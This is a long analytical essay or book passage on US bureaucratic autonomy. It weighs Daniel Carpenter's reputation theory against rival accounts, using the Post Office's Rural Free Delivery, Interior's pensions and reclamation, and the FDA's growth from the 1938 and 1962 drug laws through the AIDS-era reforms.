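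*Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz, 2000), a history written for the Postal Rate Commission, gives Congress and outside events a larger role. A postmaster general first recommended postal savings banks in 1873, but his successor dropped the idea a year later. Members of Congress introduced some eighty bills between 1873 and 1910, and most died without debate. After the banking panic of 1907 made many people afraid for their deposits, both major parties endorsed postal banks in some form, and President William Howard Taft made them a priority. Even the American Bankers Association came to prefer them to a government guarantee of deposits in private banks.

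Congress also limited the postal savings program to protect private banks. Accounts could pay only 2 percent interest, about half of what private banks could offer, and nobody could hold more than $500 in one. The department had to redeposit the money in sound local banks where it could. A year later Congress let the postmaster general alone decide which post offices would take deposits. Postal officials had got a program they wanted and considerable control over how it ran, but its opponents had limited how much it could compete with them.

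The history of parcel post is similar. Congress held no hearings on it until April 1910, a month after the House had voted to curb Cannon's powers as Speaker. By 1912 the Republican, Democratic and Progressive parties all supported it. Frank Hitchcock, the postmaster general, wanted a government monopoly, arguing that private companies would otherwise take the profitable routes. Senator Jonathan Bourne preferred competition between the government and private companies and wrote most of the successful plan. It set a weight limit of 11 pounds and charged more for longer distances, which farm groups disliked.

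The act let the postmaster general change weights, prices and zones, a power Congress had kept to itself for every other class of mail. He needed the ICC's consent, which it gave every time between 1913 and 1930. Albert Burleson, who took over the department in 1913, cut prices, raised the weight limit sharply and admitted heavier books. Librarians had long asked for the last change, but Congress had ignored them. Some members of Congress thought the ICC was approving changes too casually. They tightened the wording of the law in 1916, but Congress restored the original in 1925.

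Parcel post is therefore better evidence that the department had discretion after 1912 than that it could get its way before then. Burleson was also a new political appointee, a former congressman chosen by President Woodrow Wilson. Carpenter's theory gives the main role to middle-level officials with long experience in their agencies, and we can't learn much about them from Burleson's decision.

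### Interior's pensions and dams

Carpenter calls Interior perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the 1930s, though it seemed to have everything it needed to become autonomous. The Arrears Act of 1879 empowered it to distribute billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, its policies benefited men and women of every class in every state, and it managed enormous areas of public land.

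On pensions, Interior did what congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, an organization of Union veterans, wanted. When the department proposed to centralize the pension system, it got no response. Its millions of beneficiaries did not help it gain autonomy, because they would have punished a politician who cut their pensions but had no reason to punish one who overruled the officials paying them. By contrast, Pinchot's and Wiley's supporters believed that the officials of a particular bureau knew what should be done.

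The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave Interior another chance to gain autonomy. It provided more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West and let the department decide how to spend it. Within about a decade, the department's Reclamation Service had squandered the money. Congress then required outside review of all the Service's projects and kept tight control of its budget.

Interior received its discretion before showing that it could use it, whereas Pinchot and Wiley had spent years demonstrating what their bureaus could do. Interior's failure supports Carpenter's view that a strong reputation has to rest on real ability. It does not show that Interior's officials were less able than Agriculture's, because irrigating a desert may be harder than managing a forest or testing food. But politicians who saw the money disappear had little reason to make allowances for that. Interior had also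 lost the forests in 1905 to a bureau Congress thought could manage them better.

### Who created Rural Free Delivery?

The most detailed challenge to Carpenter concerns Rural Free Delivery, which brought mail to farms without charge. Before that, farmers collected their mail from a small post office, often in a general store whose owner was also the postmaster. There were about 77,000 of these rural postmasters in the early 1890s (Wells 2025, *Rural Free Delivery*). They were political appointees who worked for the local congressman's party and profited from the customers the mail brought in. Home delivery would take away many of those customers and make many of the post offices unnecessary.

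Carpenter and Samuel Kernell, another political scientist, disagree about why Congress gave up its largest supply of jobs for party workers. Carpenter argues that postal officials conceived the new service and built support for it that Congress could not resist. Kernell replied in 2001 that members of Congress wanted it for their own reasons. Changes in how elections worked had weakened the parties, and more members wanted long careers. They needed to do things for voters directly, and daily mail delivery was a favor that every farmer would notice.

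The two mostly agree about what happened, but not about who was responsible for it.

| Years | The department | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–92 | Wanamaker asked for funds and tested free delivery in 46 communities | Appropriated $10,000 |
| 1892–93 | Wanamaker asked for $6 million | Appropriated $10,000 for delivery to farms |
| 1893–95 | Wilson Bissell, the next postmaster general, refused to run the test | Raised the sum to $20,000 |
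| 1896 | William Wilson, who also had doubts, opened the first farm routes | Raised the sum to $40,000 |
| 1897–98 | Asked to continue, then required petitions for new routes | Appropriated $150,000 |
| 1899–1902 | Tested delivery across a whole county and began to replace small post offices | Made the service permanent |

#### The money and the order of events

Kernell explains the early years of farm delivery by party politics. Wanamaker had been the Republicans' chief fundraiser in the election of 1888. In 1890 he turned down offers of more money than he thought he could use. The Democrats then won the House, and when he came back for more, they did not want to help a famous Republican with his favorite project. They did vote $10,000 for delivery to farms, at the urging of Tom Watson, a Georgia congressman who later led the Populists, a farmers' party. Wanamaker later called Congress "the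 real boss of the department." The idea of farm delivery had not depended on him. John Stahl, the editor of a farm journal, had been campaigning for it since the late 1870s.

Carpenter had described the $10,000 as laughable beside the $6 million that Wanamaker wanted. Kernell answered that Wanamaker had requested the same $10,000 for his own experiment two years before. In his reply, *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter said that Kernell had confused the order of events. Wanamaker first asked for money to start an experiment without naming a sum, and the House settled on $10,000. The trial of 1891–92 then suggested that the service could pay for itself, and Wanamaker invited farmers to petition Congress. He asked for $6 million only after that. In Carpenter's account, Congress failed to respond to the evidence. Bissell later dismissed the program because Congress's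 refusal to fund it properly had persuaded him that it was a political waste of time.

Carpenter's chronology explains the point about the $10,000, because a sum that was enough for a first trial could well be far too small once the trial had succeeded. But Kielbowicz's history makes the rest of the argument harder to accept. It describes Wanamaker's experiment as a test of delivery in small towns and villages, which could not show the cost of serving farms along country roads. Bissell also turned down $20,000. He told Congress that full rural delivery would cost at least $20 million and that the department should not burden the public with the expense, which is a strange thing to say if his real complaint was that Congress had offered too little.

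Carpenter also argued that officials below Bissell continued to support the program. Wells agrees, and gives much of the credit to August Machen, the superintendent of free delivery. Their support may be why the department was ready to move quickly later. But the department did not start the routes under Bissell, and his successor started them only when Congress provided more money. From 1893 to 1896 Congress was pressing a reluctant department to act, the opposite of what we would expect from Carpenter's theory.

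#### Petitions and the Carroll County trial

The evidence for the department's influence is stronger after 1897. Kernell described a continuous flood of petitions from farmers. Carpenter replied that the petitions began in earnest with Wanamaker's appeal in 1891, rose and fell during the decade, and surged only after 1898, when Machen and a colleague announced that no community could have a route without a petition. If Carpenter is right, the department helped create the demand that Congress responded to. Kernell also corrected his earlier account, which had missed that the department asked to continue the experiment before Congress voted the $150,000.

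But the petition rule suited members of Congress well. Farmers sent their petitions to their representative, who could endorse them and take the credit for a new route. The department took the blame for any petition it rejected. Carpenter sees Machen using the public to pressure Congress, while Kernell sees him giving Republican members what they wanted. Both could be true, because an official can win more freedom by finding a procedure that legislators like.

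In 1899 the Post Office Department tried rural delivery across all of Carroll County, Maryland. According to Wells, it closed 63 of the county's 94 post offices, ended 33 routes run by private contractors, and replaced them with 26 carriers and four postal wagons. Postal revenue rose by 23 percent, and the experiment's net cost was only $236. Machen reported that the results exceeded the hopes of the program's most enthusiastic supporters.

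This was the sort of small, visible success that Carpenter's theory emphasizes, and the service grew from 1,259 routes in 1900 to 39,277 in 1908. But the savings did not carry over to the whole country. Wells reports that rural delivery added far more to the department's costs than to its revenue, and the postal deficit rose as a share of revenue just after Congress made the service permanent. Congress kept funding it anyway, which is easier to explain if members wanted routes to show their constituents than if they supported the service mainly for its efficiency.

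#### Where the routes went

The strongest evidence for Kernell comes from *Congress and America's Political Development* (Kernell and McDonald, 1999), a statistical analysis of which congressional districts received the early routes. Kernell and McDonald estimated that a Republican who had narrowly taken a seat from a Democrat and was running again got about seventeen routes, while a Democrat who had narrowly taken a seat from a Republican got one or two.

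Carpenter accepts that party mattered but thinks literacy did too. People who read more received more mail, and the department needed revenue to impress Congress. Between 1896 and 1910, larger post offices took in $3.37 per person in Iowa, where 2.1 percent of people were illiterate, and $2.67 in Texas, where 14.25 percent were. But the more literate districts were also more Republican, so a department that cared only about revenue would still have favored Republicans to some extent.

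Another of Kernell and McDonald's estimates avoids this problem. A Republican who had narrowly taken a Democratic seat got about seventeen routes if he was running again, but about nine if he was not. A member's decision to retire does not change how literate his voters are, so it is hard to see why a department interested only in revenue would make this distinction, and someone must have been taking members' careers into account. In 1902 Charles Landis, an Indiana Republican, warned Machen that a late start to the service in his district would lose him hundreds of votes.

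Carpenter replies that successful officials are politicians too, and that they "get their hands dirty" to build coalitions. On this view, the department gave routes to vulnerable Republicans to win their support for its other plans. That is quite possible, but an obedient department would have distributed the routes in the same way, so the pattern is not evidence of autonomy. One detail in Carpenter's reply also fits Kernell's argument. He says funding for rural delivery hardly grew from 1908 to 1912 because Republicans already had all the routes they wanted, and that it rose after 1912, when Democrats thought it was their turn.

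The Iowa records show postal officials deciding against a congressman's wishes. In 1900 Representative Gilbert Haugen, a Republican, recommended routes for the towns of Calmar and Ossian, and Calmar's banker wrote to him in support. An inspector, George Olson, found that the routes would overlap with one from a nearby town and advised against them, and the department turned them down. When the postmaster at Osage complained about another route, a second inspector, Gilbert Guttersen, told him that Haugen also wanted it changed but that department orders made this impossible.

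But Guttersen also campaigned informally for Haugen. He asked which carriers Haugen wanted him to appoint and, if he got no answer, picked loyal Republicans. Carpenter calls the relationship one of mutual dependence, which seems fair. The refusals show that a single congressman could not dictate where a route went, but not that the department could defy Congress as a whole. There were too few routes for everybody, and a Republican majority may have been glad to let inspectors disappoint its individual members.

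#### The end of the village post office

The closure of small post offices is a better test of the department's autonomy, because it hurt postmasters whom members of Congress had appointed. In 1901 Machen obtained a rule that each community served by a new route must lose at least one post office. The postmasters petitioned Congress and tried to persuade inspectors to draw routes that would spare their offices. The number of post offices still fell by nearly a quarter, from 76,945 in 1901 to 58,729 in 1912.

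The department was achieving much of what it wanted from its policy of closing small post offices, despite local resistance. Carpenter checked a notebook in which Haugen recorded changes to the post offices in his district, and found that 49 of 132 in a sample of six counties had closed by 1908. The historian Wayne Fuller had argued that resistance largely defeated the policy, since only 3 of the 42 small post offices in Hardin County, Iowa, closed, but that county was evidently not typical.

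Carpenter thinks Congress let the department close the offices because it had come to trust the department, which had invented the service, run it well and reduced the deficit. Kernell conjectures that members wanted the offices closed, since the money could pay for more routes, but preferred to let somebody else take the blame. He has no document in which a member says so. Carpenter also has no letter from before 1901 showing that the leaders of the House postal committee wanted to keep the offices. He does report that the department often hired extra carriers when a member objected to a closure, and that many of the new carriers were Republicans like the postmasters they replaced, so the party was losing less than the number of closed offices suggests.

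The available evidence suggests that both Congress and postal officials shaped rural delivery. Congress kept the program alive when the department's leaders opposed it, and electoral needs strongly influenced where the early routes went. Postal officials designed the system, encouraged demand for it and decided many of the details, which would have been difficult without the professional staff that even Kernell acknowledges they had built up. They had a great deal of discretion, but whether they had autonomy depends mainly on the closures and on private wishes that nobody has yet documented.

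#### What the new routes did

Later statistical studies measure the effects of rural delivery and bear only indirectly on who created it. In *Delivering the Vote*, Perlman and Sprick Schuster (2016) used a method designed to separate the effects of the routes from the reasons some places got more of them, which matters when politicians have influenced the choice. Communities with more routes spread their votes among more parties, though the study found no evidence of a change in turnout. Their representatives also moved closer to rural opinion, for example by giving more support to temperance and immigration restrictions. These effects appeared only in counties with newspapers, which suggests they came from the information the carriers brought.

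This complicates Kernell's account a little. Republicans in close races may have gained credit for a new route, but over time the mail also helped farmers learn about other parties and judge what their representatives were doing. Members focused on the next election might not have foreseen this, or might have accepted it.

Businesses gained as well. In *Communication and Manufacturing*, Feigenbaum and Rotemberg found that newspaper circulation rose with access to the new postal services and that investment in manufacturing increased in counties with more routes, especially where railroads were nearby. Farmers who now received advertisements and catalogues at home wanted the goods delivered there too, and Kielbowicz concludes that rural delivery increased the demand for parcel post. Congress may deserve much of the credit for starting the farm routes, but the routes gave the Post Office new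 supporters for its next proposal.

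## How did the FDA turn reputation into power?

The 1906 law that Harvey Wiley campaigned for let federal chemists prosecute a company for falsely labeling a medicine, but it didn't let them stop the company from selling a new one. The FDA, which succeeded Wiley's bureau, now decides which medicines Americans can buy, and companies in much of the world design their research to meet its standards. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the agency's reputation was the main source of this power and one of the limits on it.

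To test this argument, Carpenter needed records from outside the agency as well as its own, because a reputation depends on what other people believe. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, that he had spent twelve years on the research and used more than a hundred archival collections. These included the records of drug companies, medical associations, research hospitals and foreign regulators.

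### Audiences and three kinds of power

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, spread across multiple audiences. The FDA's audiences include legislators, judges, scientists, drug companies, journalists and patients, who can believe different things about it. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk says that the public admired the agency, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it.

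Carpenter also divides a reputation into four sides, which Henry Miller's *Drug Kingpin* (2010), a critical review by another former FDA official, lists as questions. They would apply, for example, to a decision to reject a new painkiller:

- Performance: did the agency get the decision right?
- Technical skill: do its staff have the knowledge and methods to get it right?
- Procedure: did they follow the steps that law and science call for?
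- Morality: did they show compassion for the people affected, and were they free of improper influence?

An agency can have a good reputation in one respect and a bad one in another. A reviewer who insists on another year of tests may impress scientists but seem heartless to patients in pain.

A good reputation supports three kinds of power. The first is directive power, the ability to give orders, such as telling a company to recall a product. The second is gatekeeping power, which comes from being able to withhold a permission that others need. Keith Whittington's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the magazine Reason, gives an example from the spring of 1987. A mere suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about the first major drug from Genentech, a young biotechnology company, wiped out a quarter of the company's market value overnight.

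Conceptual power is the ability to set the terms in which other people think about a subject. Carpenter again uses Genentech as an example, according to the Asterisk review. In 1982 the company ran a study without asking whether the FDA would accept its endpoints, the results that would count as success, and was surprised when the FDA rejected the product. Whatever the company thought of its drug, the FDA's definition of "working" was the one that counted.

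The law lets the FDA refuse a drug, but the company can still complain to Congress, sue or go to the newspapers. If legislators, judges and journalists trust the agency, the company will probably lose, and it also has to think about its next application, so it usually does better to give the officials what they want. In *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, a review of the book, Melnick (2011) writes that companies such as Merck, which adopted the FDA's approach to research, got relatively quick approvals. They kept the agency's trust by dropping many doubtful products early. Counting the drugs the FDA refused would therefore understate its power.

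In *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) warn that this kind of authority can endanger democracy. They argue that an agency that builds its own support affects both the ability and the motivation of elected politicians to oversee it.

### The elixir and the 1938 act

In the early 1930s the FDA was a less important judge of medicines than the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body. The AMA had set up a council in 1905 to check drug makers' claims. The council gave a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective, and the association's journal refused advertisements for those it considered unsafe. Whittington says that government regulators often relied on the council's work. Under Carpenter's theory, an agency with such a good private substitute should have struggled to become autonomous.

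FDA officials wanted a stronger law, so they put together an exhibit of products that the 1906 act allowed, including a worthless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a tonic containing radium. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors." The League of Women Voters supported the campaign, but drug makers lobbied against it. The bill stalled in Congress for five years, according to the agency's official history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

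In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and had not tested the mixture. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 71 adults and 34 children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir," which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

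The AMA broke the story, but FDA officials soon took it over. They flew across the country to seize the remaining bottles and brought reporters with them. Early press reports had played down the deaths as those of black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for strep throat. Melnick writes that black men with venereal disease were by far the largest group of victims. Whittington calls that description of the victims "not particularly accurate," and the number of children who died suggests he is right.

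FDA officials used the deaths to argue that nobody should be able to sell a new drug without a government license. Congress agreed in June 1938 and required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if officials did not act on an application in time, the company could sell the drug anyway, according to the FDA's *Promoting Safe Effective Drugs 100 Years*.

### From safety to efficacy

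The 1938 act left the FDA to work out how a company should prove that a drug was safe. Officials worked with a favored group of university professors and company researchers, and came to prefer large controlled studies to testimonials from doctors. In the 1950s they extended their control of labels to package inserts and the marketing brochures that companies gave doctors. They required a new application, with clinical trials, for a weaker dose of a drug they had approved. Field investigators began to claim the right to review factories' personnel policies. The AMA lost its place as the leading source of information on drug safety and eventually gave up its seal of approval, so the FDA no longer had a serious rival.

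Officials also began to ask whether drugs worked. Almost any useful drug can do some harm. A drug that makes one patient in a hundred seriously ill might be acceptable for cancer but not for a cold, so it is hard to judge a drug's safety without knowing what it treats and how much it helps. Opponents replied that the 1938 act covered only safety and that doctors should judge efficacy case by case.

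Melnick takes from Carpenter's account that the FDA already had the power to judge efficacy in practice, and that the 1962 law merely legitimated it. That seems too strong. Officials appear to have claimed the power well before they could fully use it. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by the agency's own account, it found about a third of them ineffective. Officials must have approved some of these before they had developed their position on efficacy. But if they had been able to apply that position consistently in the 1950s, fewer ineffective drugs would probably have reached the market.

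### Frances Kelsey and the 1962 amendments

Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had taught pharmacology, was new to the FDA in September 1960. Her first major assignment, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, was an application from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Kelsey was not satisfied with the evidence and kept asking for more. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Thousands of children in other countries were born with deformities.

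Carpenter does not think the United States was simply lucky. According to Melnick's summary, Kelsey's superiors gave her the job and supported her because they wanted tough, well-trained pharmacologists like her. This explains well why she could hold out against the company, but it doesn't rule out luck, since her superiors could not have known what thalidomide would do when they gave the application to a newcomer.

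Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had meanwhile been holding hearings on drug reform. The FDA had helped draft a bill, but the bill was failing in Congress. On July 15, 1962, the Washington Post ran Morton Mintz's front-page story about Kelsey under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off of Market." Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the details to Mintz, who confirmed them with the FDA. Carpenter calls the story "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation." President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October.

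The story of the heroine left out that some 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in what were supposed to be clinical trials, and that a small number of children had birth defects as a result. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, an article in the Milbank Quarterly, says that thousands of physicians had prescribed the drug "under the guise of research." The 1938 act did not even require companies to tell the FDA that they were testing drugs on people. The episode made the agency look competent but its legal powers look inadequate, which helped officials who wanted a stronger law.

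The amendments required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The proof had to come from "adequate and well controlled" studies (quoted in Global Health NOW). Congress also gave the FDA more control over trials, required researchers to get patients' informed consent and made companies report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.

### Did disasters and Congress do the work?

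Many scholars give a simpler explanation of both laws, in which a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public demands action, and politicians pass a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article that Carpenter co-wrote about the 1938 act, calls this the tragedy narrative and notes how common it has become. *Part III* of the FDA's official history, for example, credits the 1962 law largely to Kefauver's hearings and says that "a therapeutic disaster compelled passage."

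Carpenter's best answer is that the bills came before the disasters. FDA officials had been campaigning for a new law since the early 1930s, and they had helped draft the reform that was failing in 1962. The thalidomide disaster also didn't obviously call for proof of efficacy, since the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous, and the FDA had used its existing power over safety to keep it off the market. Congress may have reasoned, as the Milbank Quarterly article suggests, that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, but FDA officials had been making that argument for years.

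But the disasters affected more than the timing. The official history lists changes the agency wanted in the early 1930s, including better food standards, an end to false claims for drugs, and control of cosmetics and advertising. The list is incomplete, but it doesn't include a license for new drugs, and the history says that the outcry over the elixir "reshaped the drug provisions." The Asterisk review says the FDA was already seeking the authority to approve drugs before 1937. If the official history is right, the FDA gained its most important power partly because of the Massengill company's elixir.

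Some in Congress also helped the FDA gain power. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the market was "the most vivid event in building this reputation," but Senate staff leaked the story that made her famous. In both 1938 and 1962, officials and friendly legislators worked together to defeat other legislators, much as Pinchot and his supporters had in 1905, and the disasters gave them the chance to win. These victories don't show what the FDA could do without a disaster. Its use of the 1962 law is better evidence of that.

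### How a phrase became a system of trials

Congress gave little guidance on what a "well-controlled" study was. According to Melnick, long-serving FDA scientists took it to mean a randomized, double-blind trial with a placebo, run by pharmacologists they respected. Such a trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or an inactive substitute, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. If the patients on the drug do better, the result can't be due to the doctors' enthusiasm or their choice of patients. The pharmacologist William Beaver, quoted in Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, thought the purpose of these trials was to separate a "relative handful" of real advances from a mass of false leads.

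The agency also divided testing into three phases. Researchers usually test a drug first on a small group of people to learn what doses they can tolerate, then on a larger group of patients to look for signs of benefit, and finally on a much larger group to measure benefits and side effects. The forms that scientists had to complete between phases influenced the whole process, and Melnick says they often mattered more than formal regulations. Officials could usually change the forms without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires, and judges seldom reviewed them.

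To enforce the rules on consent, the FDA required research institutions to set up ethics boards. Carpenter calls these boards, which eventually numbered about 5,000, "satellite regulators." They reviewed the plans for individual studies, work the FDA did not have the staff to do. The agency checked only the studies that a board had approved, so a board could get into trouble for being too lenient but not for being too strict. If the FDA disqualified a board, the whole institution could lose its federal funds and its support from drug companies.

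Officials got a great deal of power from a few words in a statute, and no disaster or act of Congress had required them to use the words this way. But the idea of the controlled trial came from academic science, and parts of the drug industry had started using randomized trials before 1962. The FDA took the standards of one group of scientists and applied them to everyone. This would have been much harder if leading pharmacologists had thought the standards were wrong.

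The FDA's standards also spread abroad. Foreign companies that want to sell drugs in the United States have good reason to follow them, whatever they think of the agency. It is stronger evidence of the FDA's conceptual power when other governments adopt the standards for their own reviews. China began to reform its drug regulation in 2015, largely by copying the FDA's approach, and hired American experts to help. The Asterisk review cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese drugs have since grown from almost none of the world's drug licensing deals to 26 percent, though other changes in the Chinese industry may have contributed to that growth.

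### Why judges deferred

A company that disagreed with the FDA could ask a court to overrule it, so the agency's power also depended on judges. Carpenter finds a "multidecade record of deference" to the FDA in the courts. He thinks Judge Friendly, who wrote opinions in the agency's favor, was influenced by how earlier rulings portrayed the agency as well as by their exact words. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer once said, while discussing a different agency, that "the court just has confidence in certain agencies" and not in others.

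Elizabeth Guo, a lawyer, tested this idea in *Ruling by Repute* (2019) by comparing 258 court challenges to the FDA with a sample of 402 challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), all decided from 1972 to 2014. Courts upheld the FDA in 74 percent of its cases and the EPA in 55 percent. The FDA did better in disputes about facts (83 percent to 62) and in disputes about law (69 percent to 49).

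The FDA might win more often because it makes better decisions or because the EPA's are more controversial, so Guo also scored the tone of each opinion, from 1 for open criticism of the agency to 3 for open praise. When the agencies won, judges wrote more favorably about the FDA (an average of 2.36) than about the EPA (2.15). The FDA's advantage was smaller when the agencies lost, and could have been due to chance.

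Guo then found that the average tone of court opinions over the previous eight years predicted how often the agency won. In her fullest model, a rise of one point in tone went with a rise of 56 percentage points in the share of cases won. One point is half of the scale, so ordinary changes in tone would go with much smaller changes in that share. The association was weaker when she used only the previous four years, which fits the idea that a reputation in court builds up slowly.

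This evidence is suggestive but thin. The eight-year analysis had only 24 data points, all from two agencies, and Guo warns that judges may have become less respectful of every agency over the period. An agency's reputation may also affect who sues it. Guo found no sign of this, but she measured the mix of factual and legal disputes, which would not show a change in the number of lawsuits. Judges also had legal reasons to defer, since the law required them to respect an agency's findings of fact.

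### Cancer, AIDS and the agency's moral reputation

In the 1960s and 1970s the FDA's best-known critics were drug companies, economists and some academics, who complained about a "drug lag" because new medicines tended to reach Europeans before Americans. These critics were politically divided and did the FDA's reputation little harm. The agency could also turn one audience against another. Whittington writes that its officials were willing to stoke public fears of "unscrupulous" drug companies or of the American Medical Association, which some people called the doctors' trust.

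Patients were much harder to deal with. The conflicts over cancer and AIDS that Carpenter covers, from 1977 to 1992, began with laetrile, a supposed cancer drug whose supporters wanted the FDA to leave them alone. The National Cancer Institute, the federal government's own cancer research body, posed a more formidable challenge. It thought the FDA was restricting studies of new treatments too much, and the FDA could not easily present government researchers as quacks or profiteers. Then, during the AIDS epidemic, dying patients wanted access to experimental drugs.

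These campaigns brought the FDA's scientific reputation into conflict with its moral reputation. Insisting on placebo trials protected the agency's standing with scientists, because such trials are an excellent way to find out whether a drug works. But for a patient with no other treatment, a trial could mean an even chance of getting only a placebo. "It was the agency's moral reputation under attack," Carpenter writes, and he thinks this changed the agency's behavior far more than complaints about the drug lag had.

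The FDA let patients who had no alternative take experimental drugs through "compassionate use" programs. It also became willing to approve some drugs after fewer trials, or on the basis of surrogate endpoints, which are early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumor. Researchers can measure these long before they know whether patients live longer.

Carpenter treats the reforms as an adaptation by an agency that kept its principles and its power, whereas many histories treat them as a victory for the activists. Melnick's summary gives Carpenter's view some support. According to that summary, many of the attacks were really aimed at the Reagan administration, and the FDA had already recognized the problem and responded with unusual flexibility. After the reforms, FDA officials still decided who could have an experimental drug and which surrogate endpoints to accept. They could satisfy patients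 in desperate need without giving up controlled trials for most drugs.

This account is convincing about who controlled the new system but less so about who caused it. If threats to the agency's moral reputation changed its behavior, the people making the threats won something. There is also a risk of calling every concession an adaptation, which would make the theory impossible to disprove. The reforms described here did not amount to surrender, which would have meant something like a law letting companies sell drugs to dying patients without the FDA's permission. But to show that officials were following their own judgment, Carpenter would need evidence that they favored these changes before the protests began.

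### Is the FDA too cautious?

Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, argues that its officials have a strong incentive to be too careful. Approving a harmful drug can lead to news stories, congressional investigations and the end of an official's career, but when officials delay or reject a good drug, usually nobody notices.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 50 through its side effects. If officials approve it, reporters can find the families of the 50. If officials study it for another year, 950 more people die on balance, but those the drug would have saved die of heart disease, and no family can be sure that the drug would have saved their relative. An official who wants to protect the agency's reputation, or his own, will be tempted to wait.

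This is consistent with Carpenter's theory. He describes the caution of many agencies as "aversion to reputational damage." But as Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* points out, the theory implies that caution is only one possible result. Officials try to avoid the mistakes their audiences will notice, and those can vary. AIDS activists made the victims of delay visible, and the FDA became more flexible. Whittington says drugs tend to move through review faster when Congress or the national newspapers take an interest in them. So the patients who suffer most from caution may be those without organization or publicity.

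Concern for reputation can also make the agency too lax. Once officials have approved a drug, withdrawing it means admitting a mistake. An FDA epidemiologist complained that reviewers came to see an approved drug as their "own child," and Melnick says they preferred changing a drug's label to recalling the drug. Ordinary caution would have made them quicker to act on signs of harm. Both the slow approvals and the slow withdrawals make sense if officials were protecting their reputation for being right.

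The harm done by this caution is harder to estimate. Miller points to larger and longer trials, more procedures and the sharply rising cost of developing a drug. We would expect these trends from an overcautious regulator, but harder diseases or better science could also explain some of them. The Asterisk reviewer, who admires the agency, gives a "qualified yes" to the charges that it has delayed treatments and been too conservative. But the reviewer adds that the drug lag has disappeared and that the FDA has recently reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator in the world. Carpenter spends little time judging the FDA's record, and his book does not establish how many patients the delays harmed. Marginal Revolution finds him too dismissive of the drug lag.

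### Reputation or self-interest?

Miller also thinks Carpenter misses what really motivates regulators. He recalls that Frank Young, an FDA commissioner, used to joke that "dogs bark, cows moo, and regulators regulate." In Miller's experience, much of what regulators did served "only bureaucratic self-interest" rather than patients or public health. By self-interest he meant new responsibilities, bigger budgets and larger bureaucracies.

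Whittington read the same book in nearly the opposite way. He thinks it shows in detail how officials extended their own reach, and contrasts it with capture theory, which holds that regulation often ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. The book also covers rivalries inside the agency. Clinical pharmacologists, who ran drug approval, looked down on the epidemiologists who monitored drugs already on sale, and this affected how the agency treated evidence of harm. It is hard to argue that Carpenter ignored internal incentives, though he may have given too much weight to the desire for esteem and too little to the desire for money and staff.

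It is difficult to tell whether officials wanted esteem or larger budgets, because the two motives usually lead to the same behavior. Either one would have led them to campaign for the laws of 1938 and 1962. The ethics boards are more useful evidence, because an agency that mainly wanted to grow would have preferred to hire its own reviewers, but the FDA got thousands of outside boards to do the work. That fits Carpenter's theory a little better, unless the FDA knew that Congress would not pay for the reviewers.

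Carpenter and Miller also disagree about letting outsiders review drugs. From 1992 to 1994, at the urging of a White House council, the FDA paid the nonprofit Mitre Corporation to review five supplements to drug applications. Miller reports that Mitre reached the same conclusion as the FDA in every case, took two to four months and charged between $20,000 and $70,000. He sees this as proof that outside review could save time and money. Carpenter thought later bills to expand such experiments risked the "evisceration and privatization" of the FDA's gatekeeping power. His own theory gave him reason to worry, since an agency is easier to overrule when it has a good substitute. But the test covered only five supplements, and the FDA still made the final decisions.

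A more awkward objection comes from Miller, who agrees with Carpenter that the FDA's reputation had declined by 2010 but says that its power had grown. Congress had recently let the agency dictate the content of drug labels, require further trials after approval and restrict how companies sold risky drugs. If Miller is right, reputation can't be the only source of the agency's power. Carpenter claims only that it is the primary one, and Congress may give an agency new legal powers for other reasons, such as unhappiness with how the old ones have worked. But the more of the FDA's power that comes from explicit laws, the less of it reputation can explain.

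## How do agencies come to set their own missions?

An agency that resists politicians needs aims of its own. The model of delegation treated those aims as fixed, and Carpenter's histories mostly begin with officials, such as Harvey Wiley, who already knew what they wanted. Three older studies look at how an agency's staff come to share a mission. A mission is a view of the agency's central task that staff endorse whether or not the law states it. Philip Selznick found that an agency can take on the aims of the groups that protect it. Herbert Kaufman found that headquarters selected and trained staff to share its aims. James Q. Wilson traced much of an agency's mission to the work itself and the people who first did it.

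### The price of local support

Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop electric power and navigation in a poor river basin in the South. The TVA also took over a First World War munitions plant that could make fertilizer, and ran a program for the valley's farmers. Selznick, a sociologist, interviewed the agency's staff and read its files in the early 1940s, and published the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

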